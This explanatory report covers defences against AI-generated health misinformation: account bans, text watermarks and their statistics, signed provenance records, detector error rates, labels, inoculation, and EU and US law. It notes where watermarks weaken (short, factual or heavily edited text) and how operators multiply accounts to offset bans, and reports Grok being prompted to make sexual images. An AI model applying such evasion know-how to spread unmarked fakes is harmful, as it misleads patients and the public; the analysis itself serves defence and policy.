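Refusing by substance also blocks some honest uses. A novelist may need a convincing quack, a teacher may want a false article for pupils to take apart, and Costello and colleagues could not have run their experiments with a model that never argued for a conspiracy theory. A model can often help the novelist and the teacher with text that a propagandist would have to rewrite before posting, such as a scene in which the quack's patient gets worse, or an exercise that explains each error in the next sentence. Researchers sometimes need the unaltered falsehood, so developers could give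 them wider access after checking who they are.

### Account bans and shared reports

When OpenAI's investigators find an operation, they close its accounts and can share web addresses and account names with other companies. Facebook, for example, can then look for the same people among its own users, which it could hardly do from the text of their posts.

A ban limits how much an operation gets from each account:

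articles per account = articles per day × days before the ban

An operator who generates 50 articles a day from one account gets 1,000 articles in 20 days, but only 100 if the provider bans the account after two days. The operator can make up the difference by opening ten accounts, so bans work better when each new account requires something scarce, such as a phone number or payment card, that the provider can recognise if it is reused.

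Public reports can also help people outside the technology companies. An editor who learns that a regular contributor never existed can take down the articles and warn readers, though many will already have read them. Providers report how many operations they have stopped but say much less about how many operators came back, so it's hard to tell how much bans reduce the total amount of false content. Bans have no direct effect on groups such as CopyCop that run models on their own computers.

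### How a watermark works

A provenance mark shows how somebody made a piece of media. One type is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the words, pixels or sound.

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Often several would do equally well, and a random number determines which one appears. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models instead use a number that depends on a secret key and the few words just before. The text reads normally and contains no hidden characters, but anyone with the key can check how well the word choices match it. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

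The statistics are easier to follow in a simpler 2023 scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each step, the scheme uses the key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into a marked half and an unmarked half. The model favours marked words when more than one word would fit. A person who doesn't know the key will pick marked words about half the time by chance.

Suppose a text has *n* words and *k* of them are on the marked list. The number of standard deviations above chance is

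*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (√*n* / 2)

For a text of 200 words, chance would put about 100 on the list. If a checker finds 130, then

*z* = (130 − 100) / (√200 / 2) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

If word choices are independent, unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 tries. The same 65% share of marked words is much weaker evidence in a short text. In a 50-word comment, it gives a *z* of only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked comments would reach by chance.

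Text watermarks are less useful against influence operations that rely on short texts. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. The threshold is 200 tokens, about 150 words. The short comments about electricity bills that Chinese operators ordered from ChatGPT may well have been below it. A long fake article about a cancer cure would be a better candidate for watermarking.

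The pattern is also weaker in factual passages. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one next word is right, so the key can't affect the choice. When Claude corrects the grammar of a human's article, the result carries little of the pattern because nearly all the words are still the human's. Light editing of a marked text usually leaves some of the pattern, but heavier changes can destroy it.

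Even a strong match shows only that Claude probably helped with the text. Anthropic says it can't distinguish writing from heavy editing or identify the user, and its key can't detect text from another company's model. Claude's translation of an accurate vaccine leaflet carries the same mark as a false article it wrote from scratch. A missing mark proves even less, because a person may have written the text or a group may have used a private model that doesn't add one.

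### Signed records

A signed provenance record is a note attached to a file, recording where the file came from. Claude adds one to the image files it makes, using C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The software that creates the record calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture after signing, the fingerprint no longer matches.

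A signed record can hold more detail than a watermark, such as which programs edited a photograph. However, it is stored beside the picture rather than in it, and may be lost when a website processes an upload. The EU's code therefore asks providers for several layers of marking, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

Signed records may be most useful for genuine recordings. A politician who dismisses a real video as a deepfake has a weaker case if the camera signed it at the time. But a speaker in a signed video can still make false claims, because the signature only verifies the file's history.

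Neither type of mark helps unless someone checks for it. Viewers of the fake "Dr Alejandro Gómez" video on Facebook could not see its Google watermark, which Maldita.es found using Gemini. Facebook could check for such watermarks automatically if Google gave it the means.

Companies have begun to cooperate on watermarking. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the partners on Google's watermark. According to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024 and has since released a research demo that detects images from its own tools. A seller of fake cures can still choose a generator that none of these measures covers.

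### Why detectors mislead when fakes are rare

Detectors work without any changes to the generator. They look for statistical traces of AI in a picture, recording or text, and some score above 98% in laboratory tests. Baydili and colleagues cite one that separated 10,000 generated images of skin lesions from real ones with 99.82% accuracy. Detectors usually get such results on output from generators they have already learned to recognise. In tests with SynthMed, a collection of real and fake health videos, general-purpose detectors did worse on health material. Combining separate detectors for picture, sound and text helped.

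Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of what it flags, as the radiologists would be if fake X-rays were rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 1% are fake. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so the share of flagged videos that are fake is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are.

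| Share of videos that are fake | Share of flagged videos that are fake |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 40% | 93% |

A detector with these error rates would be useful on TikTok's top health videos, if Hallam was right that 40% of them showed signs of AI. But it would be a poor way to remove videos automatically across a whole platform. If 1% of videos were fake, it would delete five real ones for every fake.

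A second check reduces false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 590 flagged videos, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 90 fakes and 25 real videos, so roughly 78% of the videos flagged twice would be fake. In practice, two detectors may make similar mistakes, for example on blurry footage. A person could do the second check instead, starting with the most-viewed videos.

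### Labels and warnings

Fact-checkers' warnings address the claim itself. In a 2024 paper, Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants rated true and false news posts, and some saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, the warnings still reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

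A label saying that AI made something doesn't distinguish true content from false. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi put AI labels on news headlines. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. The AI labels lowered ratings about a third as much as "false" labels did. Many participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help.

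A good correction may also be less persuasive when people know it comes from an AI. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed their COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs with a language model. Confidence in those beliefs fell by 13.76 percentage points among people who thought they were talking to a human, and by 7.88 points among those who knew it was an AI. If the same happens outside experiments, a health service that labels its chatbot as an AI will be less persuasive than one that hides this.

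Labels do less against a persuasive argument. In a 2025 study led by Isabel Gallegos at Stanford University, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Telling people that an AI had written the message didn't significantly change that effect, although nearly all of them believed the label. That makes sense, because readers can judge an argument about taxes without knowing who wrote it. A label might matter more on a testimonial from a cancer patient, because readers are relying on the writer's own experience.

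Warning people that a video is fake doesn't always stop it from influencing them. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, after warning some of them in writing that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence on judgments of guilt but didn't remove it, even among people who believed the warnings.

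Labels on some posts can also change how people see the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with fact-check warnings in a 2020 study. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without one. They apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

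The same could happen with AI labels. Law-abiding advertisers will label their synthetic presenters but scammers won't, so viewers who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake doctor more than they do now. The effect may not be as large, because an AI label doesn't imply that anyone has checked the claim.

### Inoculation

Inoculation means teaching people about misleading techniques before they encounter them. Baydili and colleagues describe a trial by Iles and colleagues in which 854 women saw misinformation about breast cancer screening. Some had first read a message explaining five common features of misinformation. The false content damaged their attitudes and intentions less than those of the comparison group.

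In the largest real-world test, published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short advertisements that explained tricks such as emotional language and false choices. Within a day, YouTube asked more than 22,000 people to identify the trick in an example. Those who had seen an advertisement were right about five percentage points more often than those who had not. The gain is small, but the advertisements cost only a few cents per view, and one lesson can cover many falsehoods.

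People can recognise a trick without rejecting the false claim it supports, and some inoculation may only make them more suspicious. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that players had become more likely to call news false, even when it was true. The best test of a lesson about fake doctors would therefore include real doctors too, because a patient who learns to distrust all medical videos will reject miracle cures but may also ignore good advice about screening.

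### What the law requires

Several new rules apply in December 2026. Most govern how people make or label synthetic media, and none bans false health claims as such. Older laws on advertising and medicines often ban these claims when a seller uses them to promote a product.

| Rule | Applies since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, labels | August 2, 2026 | Professional users must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text |
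| EU AI Act, marks | August 2, 2026 (older systems: December 2, 2026) | Providers must add machine-readable marks |
| EU AI Act, sexual images | December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| US Take It Down Act | May 19, 2026 (removal duty) | Platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images on request |
| California's AB 489 | January 1, 2026 | AI products must not imply that they hold a health care licence |
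| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | July 1, 2024 | Protects a person's voice and likeness against unauthorised commercial use |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts separate duties on providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them (European Commission, *Article 50*). Providers must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply.

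Deployers must disclose a deepfake in a way viewers can notice without special tools, so a hidden watermark isn't enough. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the definition of a deepfake covers people who could plausibly exist. An invented doctor can therefore count as one. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on subjects such as health or politics, unless someone has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

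The Act's duty to label doesn't cover private, non-professional use, so someone who makes a deepfake as a hobby and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money this way does. The duty would cover the supplement sellers on Facebook, at least in theory, but not an unpaid conspiracy theorist. A label also doesn't make a video lawful or true, and a seller could comply with the duty by adding "made with AI" to a video promoting a false cure.

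Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The makers of Grok and DeepSeek were not listed. They must still obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU, but regulators may have to ask them for more information about how they comply.

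It is too early to judge the effect. The deadline for older systems passed only this month, and no fine under Article 50 seems to be public yet. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Act's first enforcement test in October concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not unlabelled media.

California's provenance rules took effect in August alongside the EU's, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. They require large providers to offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made a picture, recording or video. From January 2027, large platforms there are also due to show users any provenance data they find in uploads, which would address the problem of marks that nobody reads. China has gone further, requiring platforms since September 2025 to look for such data and label content they suspect is AI-made.

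### A legal duty to prevent bypasses

The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images comes closest to a legal duty to build safeguards that are hard to bypass. It covers systems intended to make such images, and general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible measures. Providers have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around these safeguards "without significant technical modification". That seems to cover rewording a request, but probably not retraining a downloaded model. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

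There is no equivalent duty for false medical articles, and one would be much harder to write. A regulator can usually recognise a banned sexual image by looking at it and checking for consent, but has to weigh evidence to decide whether a medical claim is false, and scientists sometimes change their minds. A narrower rule might cover only a published list of dangerous claims, such as advice to replace insulin with a supplement.

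### Fake clinicians, likenesses and removal

California's AB 489 bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles, letters or phrases, in a product or its advertising, that suggest a licensed professional is providing the care. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it. The law is suited to acting against a company that sells a chatbot under the name "Dr", because a board can find the company. It is less useful against an anonymous Facebook account run from another country.

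Other officials have used general consumer law. In August 2025, for example, Texas's attorney general began investigating Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI over claims that their chatbots presented themselves as mental health professionals. An investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

Likeness laws help a real doctor whose face or voice appears in an advertisement. Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets people sue over unauthorised use of their voice, and it also covers suppliers of tools whose main purpose is to make such copies. Likeness laws don't help when the doctor is invented, because no real person has been copied. New York has tried to close this gap for advertising with a law, signed in December 2025, that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. Profitable scammers could easily pay the fine, which is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later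 ones.

The strongest removal duty in the United States covers only intimate images. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform has 48 hours to remove one after a valid request. The FTC (2026) enforces the requirement and accepts complaints about platforms that have no process for requests. In one round of letters, it warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but it said the letters were not formal findings. Even in the United States, the Act would not have helped the eye surgeon Divya Perumal remove a fake advertisement, because she was fully clothed in it.

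The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as threats to public health. A misleading claim about a vitamin may be legal, so a report doesn't always oblige the platform to delete it. An advertisement for an unapproved medicine is more clearly illegal.

The Act's record on AI-made images has not been encouraging so far. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could get Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of the existing ones. She regards the Commission's investigation as a test of the Act, because regulators who can't act effectively on child abuse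 images are unlikely to do better with more disputed content. The preliminary finding against Meta over AI-made scam advertisements will test the law on material much more like the fake doctors. If it leads to a large fine, running such advertisements could become less profitable than blocking them.
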